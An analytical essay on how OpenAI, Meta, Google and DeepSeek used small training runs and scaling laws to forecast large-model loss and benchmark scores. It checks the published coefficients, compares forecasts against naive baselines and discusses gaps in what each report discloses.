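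Hu and colleagues used a method called PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers to a problem until one or two pass, and estimates the pass rate as passes divided by attempts. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tests. This can take little compute when the models are small. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could make 100,000 attempts at each of 15 problems, at 300 tokens per attempt, for about 9 × 10^17 FLOPs. That is less than two millionths of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

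Even with heavy sampling, some of the small models scored zero on some problems, as in the HumanEval example above. For these problems, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the correct answer, which they can measure even when a model never produces that answer. They used easier problems to learn how loss relates to pass rate, forecast the large model's loss on each hard problem, and converted that loss into a pass rate.

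They then used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the results of models with 2.4 billion. They trained two series of models on different data, and either fitted one curve to a whole test or used the loss to help fit a separate curve to each problem. The errors below are percentages of the actual pass rate.

| Test | Actual pass rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per problem |
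|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | +9% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The paper's abstract mentions only the error of 0.05 percent, the best of the eight. The full table shows that this result was exceptional, and that the more elaborate method did worse than the simple one on Emoji Movie, a test of guessing films from emojis. The GPT-4 report has no such table. That omission matters more than highlighting the best result in an abstract, because readers can correct for the emphasis if they have the rest of the results.

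These results only partly undermine OpenAI's reason for leaving out the hardest problems. They show that researchers can measure pass rates far below what ordinary testing would detect, and can sometimes use loss where sampling fails. OpenAI might have been able to include some of the 15 problems this way, depending on how much sampling it had already tried. But Hu and colleagues' largest model used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as their next largest, while OpenAI had to extrapolate by a factor of at least 1,000. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtested the same kind of law on open models and found that the fitted constants stabilized only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target.

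The hardest problems may not follow the same curve. OpenAI hypothesises that its power law holds for every HumanEval problem, but publishes no evidence for the ones it set aside. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as writing dates in a strange format. On five, performance accelerated with model size, so a power law fitted to the small models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models scored zero even after 100,000 attempts, which left too little data for a clear answer.

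OpenAI's exclusion was therefore defensible, but it limits the forecast's uses. For safety decisions, the most worrying case is an ability that small models appear to lack but the large model turns out to have. The closest equivalent in HumanEval is the set of problems that small models almost never solve, which the forecast excludes.

### An ability that small models got backwards

OpenAI acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The contest attracted 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

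In the Hindsight Neglect task, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5 loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the person won. Before the question, the model sees ten solved examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost. A model can learn from these examples to judge a bet by its odds or by its outcome, but only judging by the odds gives the right answer to the final question. Small models guess more or less at random. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that somewhat larger models learn to judge by the outcome, which makes them wrong more often than chance.

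Accuracy on this task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 percent for GPT-4. Extending the trend would have predicted another drop. Better measurement would not have helped, because small models' scores on this task, unlike their scores on the hardest HumanEval problems, were already easy to measure.

OpenAI charts accuracy on the task for several named models, without a compute axis or a fitted curve. The chart is an example of an unpredictable result rather than a failed forecast, since OpenAI does not report having made a forecast for this task. It is also unclear how well the chart isolates the effect of scale. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as the earlier models, and whether the version in the chart had received further training on human feedback.

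*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which OpenAI cites, had already reported such reversals, with six of the 11 prize-winning tasks getting easier again for sufficiently large models. But GPT-4 did not reverse every downward trend. McKenzie and colleagues privately received its results on five other prize-winning tasks. It did better on three of them, had mixed results on one and did badly on the last, Memo Trap. In that task, a model might have to complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". GPT-4's accuracy on it was below chance and lower than that of every GPT-3 model. The wider set of results supports OpenAI's modest point that these abilities are hard to predict, whereas Hindsight Neglect alone might suggest that scale eventually fixes such failures. In response to the difficulty of prediction, OpenAI promised to register forecasts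 for various capabilities before future large training runs.

### Competition and safety

OpenAI cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons for withholding GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method. In a Fortune interview, Ilya Sutskever named competition as the main reason and presented safety mainly as a future one, for when models might have capabilities that could easily cause harm (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). OpenAI also said it would share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

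Competition is a good explanation for the rescaled compute axis. A competitor that knew both a and C* would have a target and a rough idea of the price of reaching it. A full list of fitting runs might also show it how OpenAI designs its small experiments.

Neither reason explains the missing results very well. OpenAI could have published the predicted and actual values for all six buckets, and the error of the loss forecast, without disclosing anything about GPT-4's size or training. Competitors already knew from the text that the method had worked for most of the buckets, so they would have gained little from the exact figures. Perhaps OpenAI thought one plot was enough, as researchers often do when they write up a large project. The omission still leaves readers unable to check the phrase "almost as well" for five of the six buckets.

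## What did the Llama 3 report forecast, and can its numbers be reproduced?

Meta's Llama 3 report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), came out 16 months after OpenAI's GPT-4 report and discloses far more. It gives the largest model's size (405 billion parameters), training data (15.6 trillion tokens) and training compute (3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs). Meta also released the model's weights, so other people can run it.

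The Llama 3 report extrapolates twice from small training runs to the full-size model. The first extrapolation gives a recommended model size and number of training tokens. The second is a scaling forecast of the model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Outsiders can reproduce the first, but not with the coefficients printed in the text. They can only estimate the second by measuring a plot, because Meta doesn't state the predicted accuracy as a number.

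### How Meta chose the model's size

Meta's fitting runs used ten compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs and models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters. At each budget, Meta trained models of several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took the lowest point as the compute-optimal model.

It then assumed that the best number of training tokens, N*, grows as a power of the compute budget C:

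N*(C) = AC^α

The Llama 3 report gives α = 0.53 and A = 0.29 for its scaling law. Meta writes that extrapolating this law to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs suggests a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

The printed coefficients do not reproduce Meta's figure. Raising 3.8 × 10^25 to the power 0.53 gives 3.61 × 10^13, and multiplying by 0.29 gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, 37 percent fewer than Meta reported. Ordinary rounding cannot explain the difference, because even the largest values that would round to 0.53 and 0.29, just under 0.535 and 0.295, give only 14.3 trillion.

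The explanation is in the legend of the plot that shows the fitted line, where α is 0.537 and A is 0.299. These values give 16.3 trillion tokens. They are also rounded, and the exact values could give anything from 15.8 to 16.8 trillion, which includes the reported 16.55 trillion. The extrapolation itself is fine, but the text seems to drop the third decimal of α and A instead of rounding it.

| Coefficients | α | A | Tokens at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs | Matching model size |
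|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in the text | 0.53 | 0.29 | 10.5 trillion | 605 billion |
| Largest that round to those | 0.535 | 0.295 | 14.3 trillion | 443 billion |
| In the plot's legend | 0.537 | 0.299 | 16.3 trillion | 389 billion |
| Legend, rounded to two decimals | 0.54 | 0.30 | 19.5 trillion | 325 billion |
| Meta's published result | | | 16.55 trillion | 402 billion |

The last column, except for Meta's own figure, uses the usual approximation of six FLOPs per parameter per token. Correct rounding would not have helped readers much, because two decimals are too few. The compute budget is so large that adding 0.01 to the exponent multiplies the answer by 1.8.

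Chinchilla is a similar case. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, found that the coefficients in the body of their paper were rounded in a way that substantially biased predictions made from them, and that their fitting program had stopped too early. After a new fit, the third of their methods, which had given the odd estimate of 40 billion parameters, agreed with the other two.

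By the same approximation, training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens would take 3.99 × 10^25 FLOPs, 5 percent over the stated budget, whereas the model Meta trained comes to 3.79 × 10^25. Meta may have extrapolated to a round budget of 4 × 10^25, which the legend's coefficients also allow, or counted operations a little differently. The difference would hardly have affected Meta's decision to use 405 billion parameters. Meta observed that the loss curves get flatter around their minimum as the budget grows, so a model somewhat off the best size performs almost as well.

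The exponent also affects how much training text the law gives for a large model. At the largest compute budget used in the fit, the legend's coefficients give about 195 billion tokens for a model with 8.6 billion parameters, or 23 tokens per parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla rule of about 20. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, Meta's recommendation is 41 tokens per parameter. The ratio rises because the exponent, which was measured on small models, is 0.037 above one half. With an exponent of exactly one half, the ratio would stay at 23 and the recommendation would be about 12 trillion tokens, more than 4 trillion fewer. Meta trained only one model at the larger budget, so nobody knows whether a different size would have done better.

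### From compute to accuracy in two steps

Benchmark scores are also difficult to forecast because, as Meta acknowledges, most scaling laws predict only loss. OpenAI had dealt with this by fitting a curve directly to the mean logarithm of pass rates. Meta instead linked compute to accuracy through an intermediate quantity, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer. This is the loss on the text of the correct answer, or "answer loss" for short. Hu and colleagues had also used it for problems that small models never solved.

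Meta prints no formulas for this forecast, but its description corresponds to these two:

Step 1: L = p − q log10(C)

Step 2: accuracy = d + c / (1 + e^((L − m)/s))

L is the answer loss, C is training compute, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. Step 1 is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, as in Meta's plot, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the answer loss by the same amount. The line can only be an approximation over a limited range, because at high enough compute it would fall below zero, and a loss cannot be negative.

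Step 2 is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. A model with a very high answer loss guesses at random and scores d, about 25 percent on questions with four options. As the answer loss falls, accuracy climbs steeply and then levels off near d + c, the highest score possible.

Meta fitted step 1 only to its own small runs. For step 2 it added the Llama 2 models, an older family trained with much more compute. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which uses a similar method, explains that a forecaster needs such models because most small runs score no better than random guessing on benchmarks. Those runs provide points only along the flat bottom of the S, so they don't show where it rises.

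Combining the two families is a problem because Llama 2 used different training data and a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. On a sample of English, a Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters on average and a Llama 2 token 3.17, so their losses per token are not comparable. Meta normalised the answer loss, and the label on its plot indicates that it did so per character, which removes this problem. The difference in training data still matters because step 2 assumes that two models with the same answer loss will have the same accuracy, whatever text they learned from.

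An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose the answer loss is 1.33 at 10^22 FLOPs and has fallen by 0.03 with each tenfold increase in compute. The target model uses 3,800 times as much compute, or 3.58 tenfold increases, so step 1 predicts an answer loss of about 1.223. Let the sigmoid run from 25 to 100 percent, with m = 1.285 and s = 0.024. The model at 10^22 FLOPs then scores 35 percent, and step 2 predicts 94.8 percent for the target model.

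If the true slope were 0.028 instead of 0.03, the target model's answer loss would be 1.230 and its accuracy 93.2 percent. The forecast would miss by only 1.6 points, because the target model is near the flat top of the sigmoid. On a harder benchmark, with a sigmoid of the same width but a predicted score of 62.5 percent, the same slope error would produce a miss of almost 6 points.

Errors in the two steps can also add up. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares two-step forecasts with a formula that predicts the logarithm of accuracy directly from compute. It fits both to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicts runs up to 6.7 times larger. Averaged over the paper's benchmarks, the two-step method with an S-shaped curve missed by 4.7 points and the direct formula by 1.5. The paper attributes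 the difference to compounding errors.

This is evidence against the two-step method in general more than against Meta's forecast. Krajewski and colleagues had no older, larger models to anchor the second step. When they fitted the direct formula, they also left out runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing. A developer whose small runs nearly all score that close to guessing would have few runs left to fit, so the two-step method may be its only practical option.

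### How far the forecast extrapolates

Meta writes that its forecast "extrapolates over four orders of magnitude". The target model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest fitting run, which is 3.6 orders of magnitude. Meta has rounded up if "over" means "across", and overstated the range if it means "more than". The ratio is well above the minimum of 1,000 that OpenAI gave for HumanEval.

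That ratio applies only to the first step, however. The target model used almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model, so the second step had evidence from much nearer the target. Meta's model card for Llama 3 gives the Llama 2 scores on ARC Challenge, measured with 25 solved examples before each question:

| Model | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.7% |
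| Llama 2, 13 billion | 67.6% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 85.3% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 93.0% |

The Llama 3 report included the Llama 2 models when fitting the sigmoid, so the fitted scores ranged from near random guessing to about 85 percent. The sigmoid then had to extrapolate only from there to the target model's score. The runs of 10^22 FLOPs predicted the answer loss, but much of the relationship between that loss and accuracy came from models that already answered most of the questions correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that those runs alone can predict how a model of this size will answer science questions.

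Meta appears to have left the four smallest compute budgets out of the first step, though it does not discuss doing so. The plot's compute axis has labels from 10^20 to 10^25, although the smallest fitting runs used 6 × 10^18 FLOPs.

### A benchmark with little room left

Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it slightly underestimates the final performance. The actual score depends on the version of the model. A forecast based on pre-training compute applies to the raw models, before the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists the raw models' ARC Challenge scores separately, as 92.9 percent for the model with 70 billion parameters and 96.1 percent for the one with 405 billion, with 95 percent margins of error of 1.5 and 1.1 points. After fine-tuning, the two models score 94.8 and 96.9 percent.

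An error of 1 point would therefore be no larger than the uncertainty in the score. It would also be hard to see on the plot, where the accuracy axis covers about 70 points. More importantly, there was little room for a large miss, since even a forecast of 100 percent would have been only 3.9 points too high.

Meta does not give the predicted score, so the table shows how a forecast that missed by 1 point would rate against several naive guesses. As before, 1 means a perfect forecast and 0 means one no better than the guess.

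| Naive guess for the 405-billion model | Guess | Miss | Score for a 1-point forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Llama 2, 70 billion | 85.3% | 10.8 points | 0.91 |
| Halfway from there to 100% | 92.7% | 3.4 points | 0.71 |
| Same as Llama 3, 70 billion | 92.9% | 3.2 points | 0.69 |
| Same as GPT-4 | 96.3% | 0.2 points | −4 |

Using the smaller Llama 3 model as the baseline may be unfair to Meta, even though it seems the most natural choice. If Meta made the forecast before it started training the large model, it may not yet have had the smaller one. The largest Llama 2 model was certainly available, and the forecast looks good against that baseline. But simply guessing a score halfway between Llama 2's and the maximum would have come within 4 points of the actual score.

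Picking the baseline that works best, as the GPT-4 row does, takes hindsight, but GPT-4's score was a plausible guess. Meta's stated aim was to match the best proprietary models, so anyone who assumed it would succeed could have copied that score and come closer than most forecasting methods would. When strong models all score about the same on a benchmark, a close forecast does little to distinguish a good scaling law from a reasonable guess.

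### When did Meta make the forecast?

According to the plot's caption, the analysis lets Meta predict the score "before pre-training commences". This describes what the method can do, but Meta doesn't say when it made this particular forecast and provides no record of it. A backtest in July 2024 that used only the small runs and the Llama 2 models could have produced the same plot.

Meta's April 2024 announcement of the first two Llama 3 models provides some earlier evidence. Meta (2024) wrote that its scaling laws let it predict the performance of its largest models on key tasks before training them. The largest model was still in training, so Meta claimed to have the method before it had the final result. But the announcement contains no predicted score, and it already included results from an early checkpoint of the large model. If Meta had published its forecasts there, readers could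 now confirm that they preceded the final scores, though not that they preceded the checkpoint.

Meta's April announcement gave HumanEval, which OpenAI had also used, as its example of a key task. In July, Meta showed a forecast for ARC Challenge but none for HumanEval. Readers cannot tell whether the HumanEval forecast was less accurate or whether Meta found the ARC Challenge plot clearer.

The change has a plausible technical reason. It is easy to measure the probability a model gives to the one correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but a programming problem has many correct answers, and Krajewski and colleagues note that it is not obvious which intermediate quantity a two-step forecast should use for code. HumanEval scores are also imprecise. The raw 405-billion-parameter model scored 61.0 percent, plus or minus 7.5 points, so even a perfect forecast of its underlying ability could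 have looked several points off.

### What the other benchmarks would have added

Meta tested the base models on 19 standard benchmarks, including ARC Challenge, and published the scores for all three sizes. Some of those scores are below, along with the error from predicting that the largest model would score the same as the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion | Miss if one guesses no change |
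|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.3 | 41.4 | 53.8 | 12.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 37.1 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 7.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.6 | 66.2 | 73.4 | 7.2 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 79.7 | 92.9 | 96.1 | 3.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 2.5 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 77.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.7 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 1.3 |

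ARC Challenge is fairly ordinary in this list, since guessing no change would have missed by less on ten of the other benchmarks and by more on eight. Nothing here suggests that Meta picked the easiest case. But the most informative forecasts would have been for benchmarks at the two ends of the table. On MATH, scores were far from the maximum and rose a long way, so a forecast within a couple of points would have been strong evidence for the method. On WinoGrande and on RACE, another reading test, the largest model scored slightly lower than the 70-billion-parameter model. Those drops are within the margin of error, but they show how a method that predicts steady improvement can miss.

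A full set of forecasts would also have shown whether the errors lean in one direction. Meta reports that it slightly underestimated ARC Challenge, but one benchmark can't show a pattern. If Meta underestimated most of the other benchmarks too, the method tends to forecast low, and readers could correct for that in later forecasts. If some forecasts were too high and others too low, the small error on ARC Challenge may be partly luck. If Meta did forecast all 19 benchmarks, and the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier calculation, there was about a 96 percent chance that at least one forecast would land within a point of the actual score.

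Meta certainly made more than one forecast, but the total number is unknown. It used a similar method to choose its training data, training several small models on each candidate mixture to predict how a large model trained on it would perform. It then trained a larger model on the mixture it selected and tested that model on several key benchmarks. The report includes none of these test results, which would have been useful evidence of how well the forecasts worked.

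Anyone with enough hardware can run the released Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to measure their answer loss and accuracy on any of the 19 benchmarks. But Meta did not publish the results of its small runs or the scores it predicted, though these would fit in a table of a page or two. It had less reason than OpenAI to withhold them, because it was already giving away the model and disclosing the architecture, the learning rates and the range of the fitting runs.

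## Do the Gemini and DeepSeek reports contain forecasts at all?

The main text of Google's December 2023 report on Gemini 1.0 contains no numerical forecast of loss or benchmark scores, although Google used small training runs to plan the large ones. In its January 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published formulas for choosing a model's size and training settings. DeepSeek also seems to have tested a scaling law on larger models, but other researchers' accounts of this test do not include the size of the error.

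### How Google used small runs

*Gemini* (2023) covers four models. Google gives the sizes of the two small ones, Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion), which can run on a phone. It gives neither the size nor the training compute of the two large ones, Pro and Ultra.

Google writes that it followed the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues to decide how many tokens to train its largest models on. It may have fitted its own scaling laws, or used the published rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. If it fitted its own, it may well have had a predicted loss for Ultra, because one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods produces a formula for loss. Google also chose its mixture of training data by experimenting on smaller models, which only makes sense if it expected the results to carry over to larger ones. Google therefore relied on extrapolation, but readers cannot tell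 whether it recorded a numerical prediction for Ultra, or how accurate any such prediction was.

### A chart relative to Gemini Pro

The nearest thing to a scaling plot in the Gemini report is a chart of the four models' performance on six kinds of task, such as reasoning and factuality, based on more than 50 benchmarks. Google divides every result by Pro's, so Pro always scores 1. It reports that performance improves consistently with model size and that Ultra is best in all six categories.

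The chart is good evidence for that ranking, but it is a poor guide to how much the models improve. On three benchmarks, Google publishes comparable scores for all four models, and the size of Ultra's lead over Pro depends on whether one divides the scores or the errors:

| Benchmark | Nano-1 | Nano-2 | Pro | Ultra | Ultra's score divided by Pro's | Ultra's error rate divided by Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
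| MATH | 13.5% | 22.8% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.9% | 55.8% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 34.8% | 42.4% | 75.0% | 83.6% | 1.11 | 0.66 |

MATH shows Ultra's largest improvement over Pro when measured by the ratio of their scores, but its smallest when measured by the relative reduction in errors. This is partly because the ratio of scores has a ceiling. Pro gets 75 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, so even a perfect model would score only 1.33 times as high.

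Readers can sometimes calculate Pro's scores from the relative ones. Google lists the Nano models' results on eight benchmarks both as percentages and relative to Pro. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, Nano-1's 20.0 percent is 0.33 of Pro's score and Nano-2's 27.2 percent is 0.45 of it, so Pro must have scored about 60 percent. The same calculation for MMLU gives about 72 percent, which agrees with the 71.8 percent in the table. For BIG-Bench Hard it gives between 73 and 74 percent instead of 75, perhaps because Google tested a slightly different version of Pro. This doesn't work for the chart, where each value combines many benchmarks.

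Nobody could turn the chart into a backtest either. It has no compute axis, and the Nano models are unsuitable as fitting runs because Google made them by distillation, training them to imitate larger Gemini models that had to exist first. Google also trained its smaller models on far more tokens than the Hoffmann approach recommends. A trend through models trained so differently would not show the effect of scale alone.

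A smooth trend across categories can also hide exceptions. In image tests, which the chart does not cover, Pro did slightly better than Ultra at writing English captions, and Nano-1 beat Nano-2 at reading charts. Google also reports that Ultra solved 32 percent of 150 recent problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, while the smaller models did little better than guessing. A prior forecast would have been most interesting for a result like this.

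### An expectation counted as a result

Google does make one prediction about scale in the main text. It had tested Pro and Nano-1 on five speech benchmarks but had not yet tested Ultra on audio, and it wrote, "we expect better performance from increased model scale". Google published this prediction before it had the result, and neither OpenAI nor Meta can show that it did the same with its forecast. But Google named no benchmark or score, so almost any improvement would have confirmed the prediction.

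Pro had already beaten Nano-1 on all five benchmarks, which gave Google some reason for optimism. But scale may not explain the largest gap, which was on FLEURS, a test of speech recognition in 62 languages. Pro's error rate was 7.6 percent and Nano-1's was 14.2 percent, but Google had included the FLEURS training set in Pro's training data. When it trained the same model without that set, the error rate was 15.8 percent, worse than Nano-1's. The comparison is uncertain because Nano-1 may have had the same data, but it shows how a difference in training data can look like an effect of size.

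The report's main claim also seems to rest partly on this expectation. Google's introduction credits Ultra with state-of-the-art results on 30 of 32 benchmarks: 10 of 12 for text, 9 of 9 for images, 6 of 6 for video and 5 of 5 for speech. But the speech results in the main text are Pro's, so only 25 of the 30 appear to be Ultra's own. This is probably an error, and a harmless one if Ultra is better at speech than Pro. Still, a reader who trusts the total would mistake five expected results for measured ones.

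### Withheld scores and alternative scores

After training Gemini, Google searched the training data for leaked test material, found some minor issues, and decided not to report scores on benchmarks such as LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. This is selective disclosure, but Google gave its reason. Leakage usually makes scores too high, so leaving them out probably didn't make Gemini look better than it was.

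Google was similarly careful with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the benchmark's training set raised Ultra's score to 96.0 percent. Its comparison table reports 87.8 percent, the score without the extra training, although GPT-4 had scored 95.3 percent. The two Ultra scores are not strictly comparable, because Google used one worked example in the prompt for the higher score and ten for the lower. But if so little training on related pages can change a score by about 8 points, a small difference between the target model's data and that of the fitting runs can make a forecast badly wrong. Google increased the share of domain-relevant data towards the end of Gemini's training, so the fitting runs would have needed the same change.

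The prompting method matters almost as much. Google's best-known result for Ultra is 90.0 percent on MMLU, just above the 89.8 percent that the benchmark's creators estimated for human experts. To get it, Google sampled 32 worked solutions to each question and took the consensus answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it used the answer the model found most likely without working through the question. With the more usual method, which shows the model five solved examples, Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below GPT-4's 86.4. Google reports both results. A company that had forecast Ultra's MMLU score without specifying the method could have counted either 84 or 90 percent as a success.

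This problem has grown with models that reason before they answer. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes models whose scores rise with the number of tokens they may use for reasoning, which users can limit. Training compute alone therefore no longer determines a score. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 59.6 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt each, and 67.2 percent when it could make several attempts and select an answer. Larger models also do not always score higher. On a test of finding and using information in texts exactly a million tokens long, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.0 percent and Pro scored 16.4 percent, although Pro did better on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

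Google gives no model size, training compute or forecast in that report's sections on architecture, training and core benchmark results. In a passage about coding, though, it mentions improving its "ability to accurately predict model performance". Google was evidently making predictions by then, but it gives no figures to support the remark.

### DeepSeek's four formulas

DeepSeek disclosed much more about how it used small runs. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey since updated, reproduces four formulas from the DeepSeek LLM report. Each gives the best value of one setting for a given training compute C. The last column applies them to the largest compute budget in DeepSeek's experiments.

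| Setting | Formula | Value at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.2920 × C^0.3271 | 1.5 million tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.3118 × C^(−0.1250) | 0.00086 |
| Model scale, M | 0.1715 × C^0.5243 | 9.3 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 5.8316 × C^0.4757 | 32 billion |

The batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each time its parameters are adjusted, and the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. According to the formulas, every tenfold increase in compute should slightly more than double the batch size and reduce the learning rate by a quarter. For model scale and training tokens, DeepSeek tried ten combinations at each of eight compute budgets between 10^17 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs.

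A reader can check that the last two formulas fit together. Multiplying them gives

M × D = (0.1715 × 5.8316) × C^(0.5243 + 0.4757) = 1.0001 × C

The coefficients multiply to 1 and the exponents add up to 1, so model scale times training tokens equals training compute, as it should if M is the number of FLOPs the model needs per token. The survey calls M the model size, which a reader could easily mistake for the number of parameters. But training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so if M were the number of parameters, the coefficients would multiply to about one sixth. The table's value of 9.3 billion therefore corresponds to a model with roughly 1.6 billion parameters and about 21 training tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla rule.

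The check can catch misprints, like the coefficients in the text of the Llama 3 report, but it cannot show that the recommendations are good, because any exponent for M would pass as long as DeepSeek calculated the formula for D by dividing C by M. DeepSeek's four decimals are precise enough to make the formulas usable, since rounding changes the recommended model scale by only about 0.3 percent even at 10^24 FLOPs.

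### Where two published laws disagree

Published formulas also let outsiders compare companies. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) lists the exponents for model size and training data: 0.524 and 0.476 for DeepSeek, 0.49 and 0.51 for Google's PaLM 2, and 0.47 and 0.53 for Meta's Llama 3. DeepSeek would use slightly more of any extra compute for a larger model, while Meta would use slightly more for data.

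These differences are small within the range of DeepSeek's experiments. The table below compares DeepSeek's recommendations with Meta's, using the coefficients from the legend of Meta's plot and six FLOPs per parameter per token.

| Training compute | DeepSeek's formulas | Meta's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^20 FLOPs | 1.6 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens |
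| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs | 740 billion parameters, 8.6 trillion tokens | 389 billion parameters, 16.3 trillion tokens |

At the lower budget, the two companies recommend almost the same model. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, DeepSeek's formulas recommend a model nearly twice as large, trained on about half as much text. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek because it extrapolates the formulas to more than 100,000 times the largest budget in DeepSeek's experiments. Each law may also be right for its own company's training data. But readers cannot tell from the formulas alone why the laws differ.

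Researchers disagree about DeepSeek's batch-size formula too. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (Su, Tian and colleagues, March 2024) points out that DeepSeek makes the best batch size depend only on compute, whereas the paper's own formula makes it depend on the loss the model has reached. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites later findings that the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens. These rules are hard to tell apart when a developer always trains the recommended model size for its compute budget, because compute, tokens and loss then change together. They give different answers when a developer trains a small model for much longer than the formulas recommend, as Google did with its smaller Gemini models.

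### Did DeepSeek forecast its larger models?

None of the four formulas predicts a loss or a score, so they are not scaling forecasts by themselves. DeepSeek does appear to have made a forecast, or at least a backtest. Li and colleagues count its scaling laws among those that researchers had validated, which they say mostly means extrapolating to models a few orders of magnitude larger and checking whether they follow the law. They list DeepSeek's measure as bits per byte on held-out text, a form of loss that does not depend on how a tokenizer divides the text. They do not give the predicted loss, the actual loss or the date of the prediction, and they note that DeepSeek released no code, model checkpoints or scores from its 80 runs.

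Su and colleagues, who work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, offer a useful comparison because they published a formula for loss with its constants. They fitted it to ten models with at most 60 million parameters, trained on a public collection of web text. According to the formula, the lowest loss that a model with N parameters can reach with unlimited data is

L(N) = (1.5 × 10^14 / N)^0.076

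For a model with 2 billion parameters, this gives a loss of about 2.35. Anyone can calculate that number and compare it with the losses of real models, whereas DeepSeek's four formulas only describe how to train a model.

Su and colleagues used further constants to predict the loss throughout training, and they plotted the predicted and actual curves for models with up to 33 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as the models in the fit. They also report that the predicted curve for the largest model was reliable only after 200,000 training steps, and that the actual loss fluctuated a good deal on a type of Chinese text that was rare in the training data. But they give no numerical errors. Most of these tests used a private mixture of data, so outsiders could repeat only part of the work.

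DeepSeek disclosed enough about a later model, DeepSeek-V3, for outsiders to estimate how much processor time its training took. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates about 2.5 million hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The paper also finds that the Chinchilla rule would give 13.4 trillion training tokens for the model's 671 billion parameters, close to the actual 14.8 trillion. If the rule is applied only to the roughly 38 billion parameters that the model uses for any one token, it gives less than 0.8 trillion. Both comparisons concern processor time and the amount of data, and the paper notes that its calculations do not bear directly on performance.

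### No forecast, or formulas without data

Google and DeepSeek left out different things, with different consequences for readers. Google did not claim to have predicted the large model's results for Gemini 1.0, so there is no impressive forecast to mislead readers, but they also can't tell whether its forecasting methods worked. Google may have made accurate forecasts and considered them trade secrets, made poor ones, or made none. The remark about prediction in the Gemini 2.5 report is less satisfactory, because Google claims an accuracy that nobody outside the company can assess.

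DeepSeek's formulas are more useful because anyone with enough compute can test them. A researcher could train a model of the recommended size, along with some larger and smaller ones using the same amount of compute, and see which has the lowest loss. If another size did better, the formulas could still be right for DeepSeek's own models, because Su and colleagues found that the constants in scaling laws vary considerably with the training data, tokenizer and context length.

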